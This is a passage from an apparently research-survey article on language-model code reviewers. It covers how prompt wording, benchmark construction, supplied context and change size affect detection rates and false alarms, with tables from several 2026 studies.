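Testing how suspicion affects a single model requires keeping the code fixed and changing the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models and 435 pairs of C and C++ snippets, one vulnerable to attack and one benign in each pair. One prompt asked the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and another asked it to identify potential violations of them. The table shows how much more often each model flagged code under the second prompt.

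| Model | Increase on vulnerable code (points) | Increase on benign code (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 26.0 | 15.3 |

Mistral's false alarms rose more than its detections did when the suspicious wording replaced a neutral request to say whether the code was safe or vulnerable.

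Shahriar and colleagues also varied the consequences that the prompt mentioned, the supposed author of the code, and the result of an earlier security check. Across all 48 combinations of model and wording, each extra point of recall came with 0.99 extra points of false positives (95% interval 0.92 to 1.07). They describe the effect as a change in how willing a model is to call code vulnerable.

The one-for-one rate probably won't hold for better reviewers. Half the snippets were vulnerable and precision stayed close to 0.5 throughout, so the models could barely tell vulnerable snippets from benign ones. When a reviewer is close to guessing, anything that makes it flag more code must raise its detections and false alarms at about the same rate. For a reviewer that can tell the two apart, the ratio depends on where its threshold already is. In the worked example with a d′ of 2, the suspicious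 instruction caught 14 percentage points more of the defective work and rejected 34 percentage points more of the correct work. The experiment does show that suspicious wording did not make these models able to distinguish vulnerable code from benign code.

The models' stated reasons support the same conclusion. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 overlooked a vulnerability under the neutral prompt but called the code vulnerable when the prompt attributed it to a principal security engineer. It named the actual vulnerability in only two of these cases and was partly right in two more. In one failure, the code would crash if two attributes had the same name, but GPT reported a nonexistent dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid). The ten-word limit on explanations may have made them less accurate, but it hardly explains an invented pointer bug.

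Prompt wording has the most effect on faults a model is already unsure about. Compared with the neutral prompt, asking for violations raised recall by 11 points for vulnerabilities that require following the program's state, such as a division by zero, but by only 4 points for those with a recognizable pattern. Models already caught about 91% of these, so there was less room for improvement.

### When the prompt states the answer

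Some prompts go further and tell the model what it will find. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) told the model that each Python function contained a bug and asked it to find and fix it. That works for testing whether a model can locate a known bug, but it would be a poor prompt for everyday review, where many functions have no bug.

This kind of assertion doesn't even push every model in the same direction. Shahriar and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that an automated analysis had marked the code either vulnerable or safe. When the model was told "vulnerable", its flag rate was 28 percentage points higher on vulnerable code and 32 points higher on benign code than when it was told "safe". But GPT 5.2 caught 9 points fewer vulnerabilities when told the code was vulnerable than it did under the neutral prompt.

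A prompt that reassures the reviewer can do more damage than one that makes it suspicious. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on code smells, which are signs of poor design. Biased wording reversed between 40% and 72% of their verdicts. When the prompt claimed that the code had already passed static analysis (an automatic check that doesn't run the program), the models reported almost no smells, and recall fell to zero for some kinds. In the security experiment, a similar claim that the code had passed its pre-merge checks changed recall by only about 4 points on average in five of the models. Whether a smell is worth reporting is partly a matter of taste, which may make it easier for a prompt to stop a model from reporting it.

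Pull request descriptions often include statements like these, such as that the tests pass or that a colleague has already looked at the change. A team that passes the description to its reviewer may unintentionally make the reviewer more lenient.

### Suggesting a score

Suggesting a score to a model can change the reasons in its review as well as the verdict. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) studied 98 published health research papers that specialists had scored from 1 to 4, as universities do when they prepare for Britain's national research assessment. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 405B and Falcon3 10B) reviewed the papers with and without a suggested score.

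The models did not simply copy the suggested score. When the researchers suggested each of the four possible scores for every paper, the final score matched the suggestion 32% of the time. A model that ignored the suggestions would match 25% of the time, because one of the four would always be the score it would have given anyway. But when the suggestion was the specialists' score, accuracy rose by 6 to 20 percentage points in every configuration the study compared; for Llama 405B, it went from 64% to 84%. This increase does not show better judgment, because the models had been given the right answer.

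The suggestion changed the reasons given in the reviews as well as the scores. In the main analysis, which used Llama 8B, it corrected 31 of 68 scores that had been too low and 38 of 82 that had been too high. In reviews whose scores rose to the right level, sentences about strengths became more common and sentences about weaknesses less common. Praise for novelty or world-leading work decreased in reviews whose scores fell to the right level, but increased slightly in those whose scores stayed too high.

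Models that lowered their scores still missed most of the specialists' objections. Across the configurations, reviews of papers that a model had originally overrated covered 24% of the specialists' criticisms when the score came down to the right level, and 20% when it stayed too high. For papers that the models had underrated, the reviews covered over 75% of the specialists' praise. Specialists often marked papers down for limited practical impact or international significance, while the models tended to criticize the amount of evidence and how far the results would generalize.

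Other models extracted and classified all these reasons, and nobody has checked the labels against human coding, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap between praise and criticism is large enough that it would probably remain despite some labeling errors. An editor who tells a model that a paper deserves a 2 may therefore get a harsher review that still omits the reasons for that score.

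### Asking for fewer comments

When a prompt includes "be conservative" or "don't nitpick", Claude Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as before but leave out bugs it has found and considers too minor, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*. Precision typically rises and measured recall can fall. Anthropic gives no figures, but its account matches the reviews described earlier in which Claude Haiku named a defect and accepted the patch anyway.

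Anthropic attributes the effect to newer models following instructions more literally. Earlier models partly ignored the request to be conservative, and teams tuned their prompts to that behavior. When such a team switches to a model that follows the prompt closely, its reviewer reports fewer bugs even if it is better at finding them. The same prompt can therefore produce different reporting thresholds in different models, so a team should measure its error rates again whenever it changes the model.

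Anthropic says its later model Claude Fable 5 has noticeably higher bug-finding recall than Opus 4.8, but part of that gain could come from reporting possible bugs more readily.

Anthropic suggests two ways around the problem. One is to ask for every issue, including uncertain and minor ones, with a confidence and a severity for each, and to filter the list in a separate step. The other is to replace words like "important" with a definition, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behavior, a failed test or a misleading result. With the first, the team can see what the filter removes and adjust it later, whereas a finding the model never writes down is lost. But a filter that only ranks findings by the model's own confidence just chooses another point on the curve, and it works only as well as that confidence separates real faults from invented ones.

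### When a longer prompt does improve judgment

Some prompts both raise detection and reduce false alarms, usually because they contain information the model did not have. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote with and without the specification of what the code should do. With the specification, the tests caught all 41 faulty programs and never rejected correct code. Without it, they caught 20 of the 41, and 33% of the checks on correct code were false alarms, because the models had guessed what the code should return. On four new tasks, the detection rate was 61% with the specification and 25% without it.

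In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025), security researchers used language models to search for recurring bugs. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 4, tended to call code buggy when they had only a general request. Giving them an earlier fix for the same kind of bug, or a written rule describing it, improved results substantially. With a rule, 92% of Llama 4's reports were correct.

Information in a prompt has to be relevant to the point in doubt to help, which may be why the example results in Farrag's experiment helped so little. A prompt can also help by changing how the model approaches the task. In Mahmud's study, asking for the reason before the verdict helped Gemma.

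Asking for an explanation and a fix, by contrast, mostly made reviewers stricter. Jin and Chen, who first tested that prompt, advise treating prompt design as a way to control a reviewer's bias that may not make the reviewer more accurate.

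## Tests on real pull requests: defects missed and comments wasted

The better reviewers in Farrag's and Mahmud's experiments caught nearly every faulty short program. Reviewers catch a much smaller share of the defects in real pull requests. The best systems in a test from November 2026 found about a third of the known defects, and the strongest models in other tests from autumn 2026 missed a fifth or more. Some of this gap comes from how researchers build the tests.

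### Two ways to build the answer key

A real pull request comes without a list of its defects, so researchers have to make one. Some start from a bug that somebody later reported and fixed. They run `git blame`, which shows the change that last touched each line, on the lines the fix altered to find the pull request that supposedly introduced the bug. A model then reviews that pull request without any information about the bug.

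This method usually supplies one known defect per pull request, so recall doesn't count any other real bugs a model finds. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet. Every bug in the collection got past the original reviewers, so probably few of them are easy to find.

The tracing can also go wrong, since the last change to a line may only have moved or reformatted it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used this method for part of a benchmark called CRBugBench. They had a model check, for 1,168 of the most clearly traced bugs, whether the blamed change had introduced the bug. The model confirmed only 736 (63%).

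Other researchers compare a model's comments with those that human reviewers left on the same pull request, as in the benchmark SWE-PRBench. A model that finds a bug the reviewers missed then appears to have raised a false alarm. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human comments on 200 pull requests identified 391 issues. Reviews of the same changes by six models, checked by 80 software engineers, added 1,114 more. The human comments had covered only 26% of the final list.

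Human reviewers also comment on much besides bugs. Of the 8,639 human review threads filtered for CRBugBench, only 865 described a bug that the code's author then fixed. So a model can score badly against human comments because it doesn't share the reviewers' preferences.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns each human comment into a program that tests the code. A coding agent revises the change using the model's review, and the review counts as useful if the revised code passes. The model can word its review differently from the human's, but it may still have to propose the same fix. One review failed because it suggested a higher length limit, while the test required a particular type of text field.

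### A third of known defects

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced bugs in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and fixes from Python projects, back to pull requests. They first used Claude Opus 4.5 to remove bugs that a more careful review could not have prevented, then ran `git blame` and kept only those that led to exactly one pull request. Of 500 human-checked SWE-bench cases, 174 remained, 63 of them from the web framework Django.

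Three judge models sorted each review comment into one of three groups. A bug hit identifies the known defect, a valid suggestion makes some other reasonable point, and noise is wrong, irrelevant or impossible to act on. Two rates follow from these labels:

known-defect detection rate = pull requests with at least one bug hit / all pull requests

usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

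In the shop example, the remark about `tmp` would be a valid suggestion and the empty-basket complaint would be noise. The review would have a usefulness rate of 50% and would add nothing to the detection rate.

The table gives averages over the three judges. With self-reflection, the model rereads the diff and its own review, looks for bugs it missed and revises the list.

| Reviewer | Known defects found | Useful comments |
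|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, self-reflection | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, self-reflection | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, one pass | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, self-reflection | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, one pass | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, self-reflection | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

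Self-reflection raised both rates for every model, although GPT-5.2's gain in detection could be due to chance. By contrast, in the first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), self-reflection led models to find more defects but also to produce much more noise.

The newer result is weak evidence that self-reflection avoids invented issues. The judge's prompt included a description of the known bug, the files changed in its fix, and the comment, but not the diff under review. It also included an instruction to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. A plausible invented issue could therefore easily pass as a valid suggestion.

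### Useful comments beside missed bugs

Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, is the clearest measured case of a tool that makes helpful minor comments but misses most bugs. The judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful, yet it found only about 14 of the 174 known defects.

Asking developers whether they liked the comments would not reveal the missed defects. Gemini had a higher usefulness rate than GPT-5-mini with self-reflection but found a quarter as many of the defects. The usefulness rate counts comments and the detection rate counts pull requests, so one is a poor guide to the other.

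The valid suggestions include correct reports of other bugs, so not all of Gemini's useful comments were nitpicks. Its low detection rate is more certain than its high usefulness rate. The three judges' estimates ranged from 7.5% to 8.6% for detection, but from 58% to 98% for usefulness. Some other reviewers probably had more chances to hit the known defect because they wrote so many comments. GPT-5.2 with self-reflection, for example, produced about nine per pull request.

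The delivery company DoorDash limits this problem in its own tests by giving serious issues more weight. A critical issue counts 4, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5, so finding eight low-severity issues makes up for missing one critical issue. On 105 cases, DoorDash's reviewer, which combines Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, had a weighted recall of 53.6%, compared with 30.7% for a single pass by GPT-5.5.

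### Thirty comments per pull request

A reviewer can also find more defects by overwhelming its readers with comments. In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared their own reviewer with the review commands of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the 200 pull requests and 1,505 issues of AACR-Bench. A judge model decided whether each comment raised the same concern as a listed issue in the same place.

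| Model | OpenCodeReview: precision | OpenCodeReview: recall | Coding agent: precision | Coding agent: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 7.2% (Claude Code) | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 18.3% | 8.2% (Claude Code) | 23.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.9% | 15.7% | 8.4% (Claude Code) | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6% | 12.7% | 8.3% (Claude Code) | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 15.9% (Claude Code) | 12.7% |
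| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 27.8% (Codex) | 4.9% |

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the highest recall, but it wrote 5,980 comments, about 30 per pull request, and only 435 of them matched a listed issue. OpenCodeReview with the same model wrote 889 comments, with 301 matches. Claude Code therefore wrote about 38 more comments for each additional match. Codex wrote only 266 comments across all 200 pull requests.

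Some of the 93% of comments that matched no listed issue probably described real issues missing from the list, but Li and colleagues did not check them. The list may also favor OpenCodeReview, since several people worked on both projects and an internal review system supplied some of the candidate issues. Still, few developers would want to read 30 comments on every change to find the two that match a confirmed issue.

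The software around a model can greatly change its threshold for reporting an issue. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each change without further context, it found 42.9% of the issues at 8.7% precision. Inside Claude Code, the same model found 10.1% at 39.9% precision. GPT-5.2 gained little precision from the same move, rising from 7.0% to 9.9%, while its recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%. Claude Code thus made very few comments in this test, but very many with Opus 4.6 in the test by Li and colleagues later that year.

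### Deleting findings that the diff disproves

OpenCodeReview tries to remove invented issues before the author sees them. For each changed file, one agent explores the project and writes comments. The same model then gets a second, separate task:

1. It receives the file's diff and the comments, but none of the other code that the agent read.
2. It deletes a comment if the diff contradicts the main claim, or if the comment presents clearly normal code as a defect.
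3. It keeps any comment that depends on code outside the diff, because the agent may have seen evidence there.
4. It can't add or rewrite comments. If its answer is unreadable, the system keeps all of them.

This step is aimed at invented issues and does little about nitpicks. In the shop example, it should delete the complaint about empty baskets, since the diff shows the function returning 0. It would keep the remark about `tmp` because nothing in the diff disproves it, and it would keep an invented claim about how another file calls the function for the same reason.

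Li and colleagues credit the filter for their system's higher precision, but they only compared complete systems. OpenCodeReview also selects files by fixed rules, gives the agent different tools and reviews each file separately. Any of these could explain the difference. Measuring the filter's effect would require running the same system without it.

### Reviews that miss what people object to

The lowest scores come from changes to instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Yang, He and Zhou (*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, 2026) collected 1,912 concerns that people raised about such files in 446 pull requests. They gave three reviewers the full project, and two human judges checked which of these concerns the reviewers also raised.

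| Reviewer | Human concerns found |
|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75 (3.9%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |

Together, the three found only 132 of the concerns, or 6.9%. Codex missed some because some of its reviews were cursory; nearly a third were shorter than 600 characters.

Many of these concerns are unlike bugs in code. About a third were about something missing from the file, such as a prerequisite the agent would need. Others were about whether a rule was worth having. The reviewers did slightly better on concerns about claims they could check, such as whether a command would run, but none found more than 7% of them. They reported only one of the 146 complaints that a passage was trivial.

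AI tools had already commented on many of the pull requests in the wider study, and they both nitpicked and missed problems. Spelling, formatting and layout were the subject of 19.0% of the AI comments and 2.8% of the human ones. Missing content was the subject of 5.4% of the AI comments and 24.6% of the human ones. A person and an AI tool had both reviewed an AI-written instruction file in 139 pull requests, and in 109 of these the person raised a concern that the tool had missed.

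Language-model reviewers sometimes praised a flaw or contradicted the author's decisions. One instruction file for Microsoft's Azure software mentioned a `services/` directory that did not exist. A human reviewer objected, but OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's good points. In another project, the author had decided to focus on Python 3.12 and leave GPUs for later, and Codex recommended the opposite on both. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, and a third, about Java versions, is open to dispute.

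Reviewers can endorse faulty code in the same way. In a CRBugBench task from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described the intended behavior. In another, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the defective line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

### Why short programs look so much easier

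Older models explain part of the gap. The reviewers that Pereira and colleagues built also saw only the diff and could not run code. CRBugBench gave newer models the whole project and let them run it. The benchmark also separated bugs that human reviewers caught before merging from those that people found only afterwards. The table shows how often, across 1,000 open-source tasks, one of a model's first five findings identified the bug.

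| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the later bugs, almost the same as its best score in CR-Bench-v2. Opus 5 found nearly twice as many, so one third is not the most that models can find.

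Opus 5 leads partly because it reports more findings. On the later bugs, it averaged 6.8 findings per review, compared with 2.8 for Opus 4.8. It leads by 18 percentage points when the first five findings count, but by only 4 points when the first alone counts. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so it can't show how many of the extra findings were wrong.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Sol found 76.2%, GLM 5.3 found 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%. GPT-6 Sol found 58 that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

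Even these models do worse than reviewers of short programs, and missing context is a likely reason. In CRBugBench, fewer than half of the open-source bugs were visible from the diff alone, and the odds of finding these bugs were about 2.6 times the odds of finding the others. In two large private projects at one company, only 23% of bugs were visible from the diff alone, and detection was as much as 25.5% lower.

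Tests on real pull requests also require the reviewer to identify a particular defect, whereas any rejection of a faulty short program counts as a catch. Across the six large models in CRBugBench, agents opened the defective file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. In 68% of the misses in the security test, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory that the program would later free. All eight models commented on the right file, but four said that the memory would never be freed.

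The bugs themselves are probably harder too, since many of those in the short programs were planted.

Some of the "missed" defects may not have been in the pull requests, because CR-Bench-v2 did not check whether the change blamed for each bug had introduced it. If its links between bugs and changes were wrong as often as those in CRBugBench were before checking, a perfect reviewer would find only 63% of the listed defects, and the best systems would have found about half of those actually present. The real error rate could be quite different, since the two benchmarks chose their cases differently.

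## How the length of the work and the size of the change affect review

Real pull requests are much longer than the test programs, which could be another reason reviewers miss more in them. But "longer" can refer to the size of the change, the amount of surrounding material the reviewer receives, or the number of defects. These often increase together, but they affect a review in different ways.

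In the shop example, the author could change one line of `order_total` or rewrite the whole checkout. Either way, the team could show the reviewer only the diff or also include the rest of the shop's code, and the change could contain one bug or five.

A reviewer is more likely to flag a change that contains more defects, even if it is no better at finding each one. Suppose it has a 30% chance of finding each defect, independently of the others. It will then report at least one real defect in 30% of the changes that contain one and in 83% of the changes that contain five. Anyone counting flagged changes would think the reviewer did far better on the second group, although its recall is 30% on both.

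### Pasting in more code

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, varied the surrounding material while keeping the pull requests the same. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests in three settings:

- Diff only, about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The prompt also included a title, a description and a short summary of the change.
- Diff with file content, about 2,200 tokens. This added code from the changed files and from related ones.
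- Full context, about 2,500 tokens. This added outlines of the test files.

GPT-5.2 then compared the models' comments with those that people had left, and labeled each model comment as confirmed, plausible (correct, but not raised by a person) or fabricated. The overall score gives recall a weight of 0.40 and precision 0.25, with smaller bonuses for comments that closely match a human one or are easy to act on. It subtracts 0.25 times the share of fabricated comments, with smaller penalties for repetition and for too many unmatched comments.

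| Reviewer | Score, diff only | Score, with file content | Score, full context | Human-raised issues found, diff only | Invented comments, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 30.5% | 35.3% |
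| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 22.0% | 19.3% |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 25.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 21.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 22.3% | 41.7% |

Every model scored lower with file content than with the diff alone. Kumar describes the decline across the three settings as monotonic, but both Mistral models did slightly better with the test outlines than without them.

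Length is an unlikely cause, since the longest prompt was only about 500 tokens longer than the shortest. Kumar attributes the drops to the models losing track of the changed lines when unchanged code sits beside them in one continuous text. The biggest drops came on pull requests whose problems depend on unchanged code in the same file, where the extra code should have helped. Claude Sonnet's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on these, and DeepSeek's fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Both models' scores barely changed on problems visible in the diff when Kumar added the file content.

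The way Kumar built the prompts suggests other explanations. The added code came from the version before the change, so a model saw the old function next to a diff that altered it and may have confused the two. The code from the changed files had a budget of 400 to 800 tokens, yet the prompt grew by only about 200, so the added code may have displaced part of the diff. A model that reported a real problem in the surrounding code would also get no credit unless a person had raised the same problem, and could lose points if it often reported such problems.

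Between 19.3% and 41.7% of comments were invented, but these rates are averages over the three settings, so they don't show whether the extra code led to more inventions. The instructions called for four to six issues per pull request, however many it contained, which probably encouraged some of the inventions. The judge could also label a comment as fabricated because it referred to code outside the prompt, even if that code existed in the project.

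The detection rates are probably also too low, because each prompt showed at most four changed files, while half of the pull requests in the full collection changed six or more.

Kumar advises teams to give reviewers only the diff. The experiment does not fully support this advice, because none of the models could look anything up.

### Letting the reviewer look things up

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI got the opposite result when they let the reviewer find its own context. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it made more high-impact comments and raised fewer false alarms.

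The difference is probably that a reviewer with search tools can choose what to read during the review, while whoever writes a fixed prompt has to guess beforehand what will matter. The reviewer can start with a specific question, such as whether a divisor is ever zero, and read only the code needed to answer it. A fixed prompt may well lack that code, and whatever it contains instead gives the model more to comment on. Running the program can settle questions that reading can't, but OpenAI added search and execution together, so its comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

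Bug fixing shows a similar contrast. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-nano on 100 real bugs. It fixed 31 when it worked as an agent, looking up code in small steps. It fixed none when given a single 64,000-token prompt containing every file it needed. Length is only part of the reason, because the agent could work in several steps and many of the single-prompt answers failed because the patch was malformed.

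Search tools don't help every model, though. Half of the issues in AACR-Bench can't be spotted from the changed lines alone. When Zhang and colleagues pasted in three code snippets chosen for similar meaning, F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) changed by less than one percentage point for all five models. Inside Claude Code, where the models could fetch code themselves, F1 rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell for the other four, perhaps mostly because, as noted earlier, they report much less there.

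Pasted material can help if someone selects it well. *ChainVul* (2026) tested models on vulnerabilities that require code from outside the patch. Adding the code connected to each vulnerability's root cause raised F1 by 7.5% to 13.0%. A team reviewing a new change doesn't know the root cause, so this gain is closer to an upper limit than to what the team should expect.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, varied how much of a coding agent's log a reviewer saw and how the log was organized. Agents wrote 339 changes, and the logs recorded their messages, commands and test results. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the changes with access to the repository. Recall, the share of expected comments that the reviewer made, averaged 23.0% without the log and 25.9% with all of it, and the full log helped in only four of the six set-ups. Recall was 29.0% with only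 the agent's messages and 30.4% with a map that organized the log and linked it to evidence. A language model wrote the list of expected comments by comparing each change with a reference solution, so the differences are more informative than the absolute rates.

In one case, an agent wrote in its log that its new code would still call conversion functions that developers had registered themselves. This was specific enough for the reviewer to test, so it registered a function that always returned 999, ran the new code and got 1 instead of 999. The rest of such a log is mostly command output and abandoned code, which would explain why reviewers benefited more from seeing less of it.

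### Why finding counts don't show accuracy

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, breaks down the company's internal reviews by size of change. The review tool reported findings on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and on 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

The large changes had 15 times as many findings as the small ones but were more than 20 times as long. The reviewer made fewer than 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines on large changes, compared with more than 10 on small ones. It may be skimming large changes, or it may equally be raising too many objections to small ones.

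To see why, suppose that every large change has 1,000 lines, every small one has 50, and each real finding describes a different defect. The table shows the best results the reviewer could have achieved under two made-up defect rates.

| Defects per 1,000 lines | Lines in the change | Defects in the change | Findings | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
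| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 7.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 7.5 | 100% | 67% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

If the code has 10 defects per 1,000 lines, the reviewer misses at least a quarter of the defects in large changes. If it has 5, at least a third of the reviewer's findings on large changes and at least half of those on small changes are wrong. The number of findings is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which is true. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but that doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer missed. Anthropic also assigns more agents to larger changes, so the number of findings depends on the number of agents as well as the size of the change.

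### Keeping the defect the same

A comparison by size can mislead even when the defects are known. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, call diff size the "dominant predictor" of performance because Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 was 0.66 on diffs under 10 lines and only 0.04 on those over 150. But nearly all the small diffs contained planted bugs, while every diff over 50 lines was a real pull request. Among the diffs over 50 lines, F1 was low at every size, at 0.07 for those up to 150 lines and 0.04 for longer ones. The real pull requests were also bug fixes, and the answer key counted the lines that each fix changed as the defect. If the models were reviewing the fixes, they lost points for not reporting bugs that the fixes had already removed.

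CRBugBench offers better evidence because all of its bugs come from real changes. Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of size while accounting for the type of change, the severity of the bug and whether it was visible in the diff. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of changed lines, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with 41% lower odds of finding the bug. At those odds, a reviewer with a 60% chance of finding a bug would have about a 47% chance if the change were one standard deviation larger. Each additional kind of file in the change, such as tests or build settings, was associated with about 20% lower odds. The size of the whole repository made no detectable difference, which fits the idea that code the reviewer can look up does little harm until the reviewer opens it.

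These are associations, and bugs in large changes may be harder in ways the researchers didn't measure. A cleaner test is to put the same defect in files of different lengths. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, did this with 15 vulnerabilities: five each of cross-site scripting (which lets attackers run code in a visitor's browser), SQL injection (which lets them alter database queries) and path traversal (which lets them reach files outside a permitted folder). They moved each one through files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters in steps of 500, filling the rest with other code from the same project.

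Sovrano and colleagues tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, locate vulnerabilities in code files. All six did worse as the file grew and as the vulnerability moved toward the end, and position had a stronger effect than size. In the longest files, the models' wrong answers mostly pointed to lines near the beginning. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that the models learned to favor those lines because real vulnerabilities are more common early in a file.

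In an older experiment, *Bug In the Code Stack* (2024), models looked for one planted bug in Python code of increasing length. Length affected some models much more than others.

| Model | Accuracy at 500 tokens | Accuracy at 4,000 tokens | Accuracy at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 74% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 72% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 50% | 18% |

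All four models were about equally accurate on the shortest code, so a test on short programs would not have shown the gap between them on longer code. These models are several generations old, and current ones may well lose much less accuracy as code gets longer.

Sovrano and colleagues note that models often overlook information in the middle of ordinary documents and do better with the beginning and end. But in the experiments that show this, the model usually has to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. The same pattern may not hold for finding a flawed argument in a long paper, because the model has to judge what it reads.

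Length can also make code look more suspicious. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) tested four vulnerability detectors, including CodeBERT and CodeT5. Given a vulnerable program and its fixed version, the detectors rated the vulnerable one as more dangerous in only 12% to 28% of pairs. Padding the vulnerable version with comments until it was longer than the fixed one raised this to between 59% and 91%. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the detectors were relying partly on length. These detectors are much smaller than the large language models that teams use as reviewers, and the larger models may not rely on length in the same way.

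### Whether to split large changes

Yang and colleagues advise splitting unrelated changes into smaller pull requests. Their estimates support this only indirectly, because none of these studies split a large pull request and compared the reviews before and after.

The closest evidence comes from Sovrano and colleagues, who also cut 794 vulnerable files into pieces and showed the models one piece at a time. With the best piece size for each model and type of vulnerability, recall rose by a relative 37% on average. GPT-4o's recall on cross-site scripting, for example, rose from 31% to 41%. Some of this gain probably came from extra guesses, because the models named one suspicious line per input and so had ten tries at a file cut into ten pieces.

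Splitting also caused more false alarms, mostly because the pieces lacked context. Every model objected to a database query that included a user's input, because the code that made the input safe was in another piece. The best piece size varied with the type of vulnerability, from 500 characters for cross-site scripting to as much as 6,500 for path traversal.

A reviewer with access to the repository can avoid some of these false alarms. In OpenCodeReview, Li and colleagues assign each file to a separate agent, which can read the changes to other files but comment only on its assigned file. The agents use six tools that return limited amounts of text. This design is meant to keep each task small without hiding the rest of the change.

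Dividing the review among several agents had mixed results in CRBugBench. When GPT-5.6 Sol delegated parts of a review to other agents, the share of bugs identified in its first five findings rose by 6.0 percentage points for bugs that people had found after merging, but fell by 3.7 points for bugs found before merging. The delegated reviews cost more than three times as much.

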